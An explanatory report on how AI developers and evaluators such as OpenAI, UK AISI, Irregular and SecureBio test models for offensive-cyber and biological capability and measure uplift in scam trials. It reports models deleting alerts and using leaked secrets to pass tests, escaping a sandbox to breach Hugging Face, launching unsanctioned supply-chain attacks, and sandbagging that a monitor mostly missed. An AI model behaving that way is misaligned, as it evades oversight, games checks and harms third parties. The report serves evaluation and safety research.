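Some individual results are more informative than the total. In one new scenario, a model had to realise that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, reverse engineer it and attack the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers supplied some of the technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. But it failed the scenario that most directly tested whether it could evade detection software.

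In two of the range's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex used secrets that a logging service in the test infrastructure was leaking by mistake. In the detection scenario, the model had set off too many alerts to be allowed to finish, so it deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI repaired the fault, the model tried similar tricks and failed. In the other scenario, it took a password from the logs instead of finding the cryptographic flaw that was supposed to reveal it. It found the flaw after OpenAI closed the shortcut.

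If OpenAI had missed the first fault, the score would have been 13 out of 15, or 87%, and the model would have appeared able to avoid detection when it had only erased the evidence. But real companies also run badly configured logging services, and a model that can find one would be useful to a criminal. OpenAI described both cases as realistic but unintended.

### Irregular's tests, from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

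Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, gave a less favorable assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex. It allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge, with web search and high reasoning effort, and restarted it when it gave up. The model did well on short, well-defined tasks but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that require choosing between routes and recovering from errors. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of the attack over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

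Irregular judged GPT-5.3-Codex broadly similar to its predecessors, whereas OpenAI found a clear improvement on its own cyber range. The most likely reason is that Irregular's scenarios were harder. Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool but ran the older models in Irregular's own software, so it did not test the versions under quite the same conditions.

Seven months later, Irregular's results for Astra were very different:

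| Irregular's test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved at least once | None | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench average success rate | 0% | 27% | 59% |
| Short network attacks, average | 86% | Not listed | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, average | 72% | Not listed | 100% |
| Avoiding detection, average | 53% | Not listed | 52% |

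Astra's average of 59% is a better guide to a single attempt than "nine of ten", which again gives full credit for one success. Stealth, in the last row, hardly changed. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on only a subset of its short challenges, so the two figures may not cover identical tasks, but they suggest that stealth improved much less than the other skills. Most ranges give little weight to stealth.

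### The UK institute's 32-step exercise

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

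The best single run reached 22 steps. That is 69% of the steps but only about six of the 14 hours of work (43%), because the later steps take longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This matters for misuse because an attacker can buy more tokens without any technical skill.

In a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Within months, newer models had completed both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate exercise in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate exercise in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also did better than the version UK AISI had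 tested shortly before, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if the name stays the same.

Downloadable models followed some months behind. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on its ranges as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It estimated the overall lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Another downloadable model, Kimi K3, later completed a simulated network attack in tests by government agencies, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the strongest models in the comparison averaged 20. A model can evidently complete some intrusions without the ability to write an advanced exploit, so a developer who runs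 only exploit tests could miss a dangerous skill.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

UK AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It assigns each task in a separate set of short, self-contained problems the time that a human expert would need, then estimates from a model's successes and failures the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, for example. If horizons double every d months, a horizon that starts at H₀ will after t months be

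H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The estimate depends on several choices. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what the models can do but keeps their results comparable. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that UK AISI could not calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test cannot show where that model starts to fail.

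Other estimates are close. Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. UK AISI's February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The claim that task length has been doubling in months is therefore fairly well supported, but the trend is not a secure basis for predicting when a model will break into a defended bank, because these tasks have no defenders and each is much narrower than an intrusion.

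### A hardened network with no planted route

Designers of a range normally build in a sequence of weaknesses so that there is something to find. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers considered likely threats and submitted the design for a security review, but planted no route to compromise. Failure on such a range is ambiguous, since there may be no way in, but success is much stronger evidence of capability than success on an ordinary range.

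UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds times and estimated costs.

| Model, with cyber safeguards off | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
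| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

These success rates per run are far more informative than a pass given for one success in 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 78%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its true rate is probably higher. But that rate applies to only one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Administrators of real networks make errors too, but because of the head start,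 the result may exaggerate how well the model would do against the network as designed.

### Attacks on real software

OpenAI went further with Astra by having it attack widely used products in a laboratory, including a browser and an operating system kernel. The model had to find and exploit flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts could only supervise for safety and check the results. They could not suggest where to look or stop the model from pursuing dead ends, as they usually do when an AI system does such work. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the target, and common research tools. It had web access and could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the job in parallel.

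After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's sandbox. OpenAI's experts then determined that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. This second success is much better evidence of Astra's ability, which the first alone would have overstated. In less than 12 hours, Astra also built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine running the operating system in a hardened configuration. That kind of exploit is useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

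OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and sensibly withheld the product names, because people might still be running unpatched copies. As a result, outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were. Two successes also don't give a success rate, and elapsed time is a poor measure of the total work when up to 64 subagents are running. If all of them had run throughout the first 29 hours, their work would total more than 1,800 hours.

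Irregular's FrontierCyber supplies the missing breadth. It has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 34 (15%). Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the results varied by difficulty as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
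|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, so the labels are a poor guide to what models find difficult. The zero score on Elite challenges is also weak evidence of a limit on capability, because a model that could solve each one 35% of the time would still fail all seven about once in 20 tries. Irregular's observation that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target is more important, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests. The two may have defined "hardened" differently, or Astra may have needed the time and subagents that OpenAI gave it.

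### How scores became ratings

OpenAI's policy has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
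- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

No single score corresponds to either definition. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the minimum that OpenAI had set on each of its three benchmarks, so the company could no longer rule out High capability and treated the model as High. Irregular could not get the model to complete any scenario, but this did not change the decision. Irregular described the rating as a conservative approach to deployment.

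That was a reasonable way to use imperfect tests. Wrongly treating a model as High places unnecessary restrictions on some honest users, while the opposite mistake could help people cause severe harm. But the rule depends on tests that a model without the dangerous capability would fail. Once models saturate the benchmarks, as they soon did with OpenAI's CTFs and CVE-Bench, a "cannot rule out" result reflects the limits of the tests more than the model's capability.

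The Critical rating began with the same reasoning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra met the threshold. By then the company had results from the browser and operating-system tests and from an exploit benchmark built on 20 recent flaws.

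Most of this evidence concerns building exploits, so it fits the first condition better than the second. Even for the first condition, OpenAI had to decide whether its two laboratory targets, together with the benchmarks and Irregular's findings, amounted to "many" hardened systems. Someone who put more weight on the failures Irregular reported against fully hardened targets could have stopped at "cannot rule out". Zero Energy later supplied the kind of evidence the second condition calls for, and UK AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. UK AISI published these results three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so they could not have informed OpenAI's decision.

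Other companies decide by different rules. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its cyber level by how much a model adds to the expected harm from high-impact attacks. A test score above an alert threshold leads to a closer assessment but does not establish that the model has reached the level. DeepMind's definition is closer than OpenAI's to uplift, and so to what people worry about, but a cyber range cannot measure uplift without a comparison group of human attackers. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for a test score to cross. The company has still restricted access to its most capable cyber models, but outsiders cannot check that decision against a published limit.

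### From a range to a real network

Many range results come from networks with no one defending them. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that its range did not yet represent a hardened target whose defenders might notice and disrupt the model. Even a small chance of being stopped at each step can greatly reduce a model's success rate over a long attack. If a model always completed a 32-step exercise without defenders, an independent 1% chance of being stopped at each step would lower its success rate to about 72%, and a 5% chance would lower it to about 19%.

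Real defenders vary widely. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two organisations by a human team from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The team got into both, but the water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organisation received security alerts and failed to act on them. A range with no defenders models the government organisation fairly well but is a poor model of the water facility. A developer could report results for both cases by running the same range with and without an active defence. UK AISI has said that it is adding such defences to its ranges.

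Emulated networks are also tidier than real ones. OpenAI noted that its scenarios lack the clutter that builds up over years of use, which makes the best attack route easier to spot. But a neglected real network could also be easier to attack, because it contains forgotten machines and old passwords that no designer would think to add. To test models on a system built for real use, UK AISI spent two weeks having several of them help staff find and fix real configuration faults in a staging copy of its research platform. The exercise doesn't measure how often intrusions would succeed, because defenders with full permission were looking for faults, but it does show that the models' skills carry over to systems that weren't designed as tests.

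### Containing the tests

A realistic test of a capable model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, 2026). The breach was accidental, since no user had asked for an attack on another company, but it resulted from the way evaluators measure intentional harm. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the breach, but capability tests normally run with those safeguards off.

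OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs without safeguards, and Astra never did.

UK AISI got a more worrying result than OpenAI. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. Both organisations had switched off the cyber safeguards, so safeguards cannot explain the difference between their results, but the scenarios may. OpenAI based its trap on an incident it already knew about, while UK AISI looked at a wider range of behaviour, including attacks through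 the software that a target depends on. OpenAI cautioned that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. A test laboratory deciding how strictly to isolate Astra would be safer planning around UK AISI's finding.

UK AISI avoided real damage by having other language models simulate the entire environment, including the results of every command. But an attack may work on a simulated server and fail on a real one, so the method is better suited to measuring what a model attempts than what it can achieve. Capability tests need real software, which evaluators usually run without an internet connection, as Irregular did in its tests of Astra. An actual attacker would be online and able to look up recent flaws and download tools, so a model that fails offline might succeed with that help.

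## Capability tests for weapons design

Developers also test whether coding agents can help with weapons, and nearly all the numbers they publish concern biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in its biological and chemical category, as it did other models in the GPT-5 series. It had given the earlier ChatGPT agent the same rating in July 2025. That product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, describes the rating as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

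### Why a coding model gets a biology test

GPT-5.3-Codex combined the programming skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, so users could ask it to troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure as well as a crashed program.

Some biological design also consists of running software. Researchers use programs to predict protein shapes, propose genetic sequences and choose which variants to make in a laboratory. An agent that can get these programs working could help a biologist who doesn't write code, whatever the biologist intends to make.

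OpenAI tests for two levels of danger. It rates a model High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known, severe threats. It rates a model Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. The tests for High are written questions about laboratory work, while those for Critical mostly require the model to predict the results of experiments.

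### Questions about laboratory work

OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, so its four tests for High capability cover troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and seldom write down.

Each question in the virology test describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so the experts' average score of 22%, though low, is well above chance.

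ProtocolQA inserts serious errors into commonly published procedures, describes the failed result, and asks for a correction. OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote down procedures they had used, altered any that came from a publication, and introduced realistic mistakes.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra, refusals marked wrong | Astra, refusals marked right |
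|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded the 22% expert average in virology but fell short of the 42% median on ProtocolQA. It scored about the same as its predecessor on the other two tests. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds.

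Whether Astra passed the two short-answer tests depended as much on the experts as on the model. Its scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench were only seven percentage points apart, but the experts' 80th percentile was 54% on ProtocolQA and 36% on TroubleshootingBench. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile lies around the third- or fourth-highest score, so recruiting a few different experts could have changed it noticeably. OpenAI also called the 54% an expert consensus in the GPT-5.3-Codex card but an 80th percentile in the Astra card.

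OpenAI thinks models may have saturated the tacit-knowledge test and may be close to saturating TroubleshootingBench, and it is considering retiring both. This view is easier to understand for the tacit-knowledge test, because Astra missed more than a third of the TroubleshootingBench questions even with every refusal counted as correct. Perhaps some of those questions have disputed answers, which would put the realistic maximum well below 100%.

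Even a perfect baseline would compare the model with experts answering questions, not with a novice working in a laboratory. A novice may not notice which detail of a failed experiment matters, and so may never ask the right question. OpenAI accepts that laboratory trials with novices could change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

### Refusals that hide ability

A model that refuses a question may know the answer. If it answers c of n questions correctly and refuses r, evaluators can report three different scores:

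- c / n marks refusals wrong and can understate ability.
- (c + r) / n marks refusals right and gives an upper bound.
- c / (n − r) leaves the refused questions out.

Astra's results on the tacit-knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Its score is 63.3% if refusals count as wrong, 90.0% if they count as correct, and 86.4% if they are excluded. The threshold is 80%, so counting refusals as wrong would have put Astra below it. This was the only one of the four tests where the way refusals were scored changed the outcome.

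OpenAI uses the upper bound to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, excludes refused questions. Its method is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may have been harder than the rest.

The upper bound is useful for making cautious decisions about safeguards, but it is a poor measure of progress because it rises when a developer trains a model to refuse more. A model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large increases in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

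Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a model appear to have got worse. GPT-5.2-Thinking seemed to do badly on the tacit-knowledge test, but OpenAI found that it had refused 30% of the questions or given only a safe partial answer. GPT-5.3-Codex did this on 8.3% of questions and GPT-5.2-Codex on 0.1%. Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of this problem, and OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra for most of its tests for the Critical threshold.

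### Predicting unpublished experiments

For Astra, OpenAI introduced three prediction tests based on unpublished laboratory data and kept a fourth from earlier releases. A model cannot have memorised unpublished results, so contamination is much less of a concern than in the exploit benchmarks.

- **AAV capsid packaging.** AAV is a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The model receives measurements for 5,000 variants of its shell and predicts how well 1,100 others will package genetic material. It can write and run Python code and search the web.
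- **SHP2 protein function.** The model receives measurements for about half of 411 mutations to a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest.
- **Cell entry.** The model predicts how readily laboratory stand-ins for animal viruses, which cannot reproduce, will enter cells with receptors from different mammals.
- **Phage–plasmid co-evolution.** The data come from a 30-day experiment with viruses that infect bacteria. At each stage, the model sees the results so far and predicts which mutations will appear next.

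| Test | Measure | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, better version | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| SHP2 protein function | Mean R² | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

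A rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order matches the true order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. R² compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

Astra's 0.40 means its squared errors were about 40% smaller than that person's. The negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving a low probability to a mutation that occurred. If OpenAI averages it over mutations and uses natural logarithms, a predictor at the threshold would give the typical observed mutation about 24 times the probability Astra gave it, since e^(12.58 − 9.40) ≈ 24.

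None of the models crossed a threshold. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits, but it was little better on these tests and did worse on the co-evolution test. GPT-6 Sol, which is also much weaker than Astra at cyberattacks, slightly outscored it on two of the four tests. Progress in software work evidently does not carry over automatically to biological prediction. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 on the SHP2 test and its helpful-only version scored 0.35.

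A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, though the same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming on its own initiative. The experiment is not evidence that Astra does this, because it was following instructions.

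The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised the same worry about the models OpenAI released in November. Their scores had fallen slightly on the tests for a High rating and risen slightly on the tests for a Critical one. OpenAI again rated them High but not Critical in biology, which Mowshowitz thought was probably right.

### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds for High are based on people's scores on the same questions. OpenAI has published no such scores for the prediction tests. It set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and relied on expert guidance for the AAV test.

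Simple baselines made some of the scores easier to interpret. ESM-2, a freely available model of protein sequences, scores 0.288 on the AAV test, so a model with a similar score would add little to what anyone can already do. For the co-evolution test, OpenAI built a baseline from the genes and positions that had mutated repeatedly in other runs of the experiment.

OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and expects to revise them and the tests. This is appropriate, because nobody has observed what score a model gets when it can help design a dangerous pathogen. The surveyed experts gave informed guesses about what scores would worry them, but different experts might have chosen quite different numbers.

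The tests are also deliberately indirect. The cell-entry experiment involved no new mutations, and the co-evolution experiment used viruses that cannot infect people. OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of single changes to SHP2 is more constrained than inventing something new, so a model that does badly at it may be far from Critical. That is plausible for a model working alone, but even a moderately accurate ranking of candidates could save effort for an expert with a laboratory, who could test many and would need only one to work.

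OpenAI retired two older prediction tests for reasons that show how fragile such measurements can be. In one, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct each time, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some interim versions inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". Anyone who knew this could score 20% by guessing, and the threshold was only 30%. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%.

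In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to proteins that control genes. Astra had to beat Ledidi, a free design program, in 90% of 550 tasks and did so in 11%. But another AI model graded the designs, and OpenAI never checked them in a laboratory, so a strong model could have raised its score by learning to exploit the grader's mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section for biological tests that inform the company but do not determine the model's rating. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model carries out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI has no threshold for this test yet. OpenAI also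 asked two leading experts in pandemic science to seek new threat ideas from a helpful-only version of the model, using minimal, open-ended prompts. They found it weak at combining known concepts into anything new. The details stayed within the testing group, so their finding is useful but hard for others to check.

### SecureBio's tests from outside the company

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio shifted from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Astra's results suggest why this shift matters. Astra scored a record 57.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, which OpenAI also uses, but its score on highly specialised biology was 61.6%, down from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gains were clearer on tasks that required it to use tools.

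One of these tests, ReproBAIT, gives an agent the scientific paper describing a biological AI model and asks it to rebuild the model. SecureBio then compares the rebuilt model's performance with that reported in the paper. Across six tasks, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. If agents can do this reliably, withholding a model's software while publishing the paper gives less protection against misuse.

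GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A score above 100% means the rebuilt model outperformed the original. The size of the improvement over Sol is uncertain, because Sol averaged 82% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, almost the same as Astra. The lower figure for Sol may reflect a different selection of tasks or a different version of the model.

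SecureBio also tests whether an agent can get past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The helpful-only versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same, at 0.728 and 0.726. Astra produced the first response to earn full credit, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the response would work efficiently and reliably in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower, at 0.698.

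The same test exposed a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. With OpenAI's outside filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and continued, which SecureBio considered only a partial protection. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, four days after it received access. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request before the public release on November 17. Versions with the filters on had always refused every request, so users would probably have been blocked anyway. But the model's own refusals matter if someone evades the filters or has trusted access without them.

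SecureBio built BioTIER, a broader test of refusals, from 542 prompts by 15 experts (*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*). It includes 249 high-risk prompts about the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse for everyone, and harmless prompts that a model should answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones correctly. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

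OpenAI's own figures for Sol are much better, with 94.3% of its responses to severe biological requests rated safe, compared with 99.8% for Astra. OpenAI's measure can count a harmless partial answer as safe, while BioTIER counts refusals, and the two organisations used different prompts. Astra was safer than Sol on OpenAI's measure but wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol.

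SecureBio's staff also questioned Sol directly and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement. This is the considered opinion of specialists, not a measurement of uplift.

### Chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons

The Astra card has no separate capability score for chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biological tests to rate the combined biological and chemical category. This is a defensible use of scarce expert time, but a model's skill at virology is weak evidence of its skill at chemistry.

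Anthropic likewise concentrated on biology when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The threat models in the system card's "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear" section focused on biological risks, and the listed tests covered subjects such as virology, acquiring biological weapons and screening DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help and released it with stronger safeguards. That decision is little evidence of how much the model could help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

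Most published evidence on explosives and other weapons is about refusals. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes requests to produce or modify weapons or explosives and to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It measures whether the model will assist with such requests, not whether it is able to.

In early 2025, OpenAI published scores on tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge in system cards such as the one for o3-mini. Those tests measured what a model knew, not whether it could help design a weapon. The Astra card reports no nuclear or radiological scores. There appear to be no published capability scores for explosives or conventional weapons, including drones and guidance software, where a code model's skills are most directly relevant. Steering an aircraft and following an object with a camera are largely programming problems,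 which people also solve for farming, filming and rescue work. Current models' general programming ability suggests that they could do much of this programming, but nobody has published a measurement of how far that ability extends to a working weapon.

In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues rated help with a weapons system improbable because Codex was limited in the size of project it could complete. That reason no longer holds, because coding agents now complete much larger projects. A new estimate would also have to account for everything a weapon needs besides software, including materials, manufacturing and testing.

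## Experiments with people: scams, novice attackers and novice biologists

A capability test measures what a model can do alone or with expert testers. Real users may ask the wrong question, overlook a mistake in the answer or give up. An uplift trial accounts for these failings because it measures what people achieve with and without the model.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use the model as well as ordinary tools. The control group has only the ordinary tools, usually the internet with AI features blocked. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance, and the researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

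The researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance. If a model has no effect but they test 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 46% chance of getting at least one false positive.

They report the difference between the groups with a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If a share p₁ of the n₁ people with the model succeed, and a share p₀ of the n₀ people without it, the 95% interval is approximately

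(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

For example, if 30 of 100 people succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22. The difference is not statistically significant, but the model could still have doubled the success rate.

A trial is the most direct way to measure what a model adds, because the control group provides a baseline that researchers have to assume in other tests. But most published trials use the internet as the baseline, so they measure what language models add as a whole, not the marginal risk of one release.

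### Phishing emails

In phishing experiments, researchers usually randomize which messages the targets receive, not which fraudsters get help from a model. The results therefore show how well AI-written messages work, which is only part of what a fraudster might gain from a model.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link. The participants were students and others connected with universities who had signed up in return for a $5 gift card or donation and expected targeted marketing.

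| Email | Use of the recipient's details | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to pass email filters | Very little | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Name and academic setting, otherwise the same for everyone | 54% |
| Written by AI | Individual projects, interests and colleagues | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | Individual projects, interests and colleagues | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the AI emails beat the spam by 42 percentage points, give or take 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI emails tied with the human experts' emails, but the true difference could be up to about 28 points in either direction. The experts wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the trial cannot show whether the AI writes better or worse than an expert with the same information. It does show that an automated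 campaign can work well without anyone researching each target by hand.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the study shows that AI-written emails can work, but not whether they work better than human-written ones. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

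The 91 emails from Meta's model got eight clicks, and the 40 from DeepSeek's got none. But the average click rate was about 4.5%, and at that rate 40 emails would get no clicks about one time in six, so the difference is weak evidence that one model is more persuasive than another. In both studies, a click does not mean the person would have entered a password or sent money.

### A week of conversation

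Some frauds depend on weeks of friendly conversation before anyone mentions money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested this trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one partner was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

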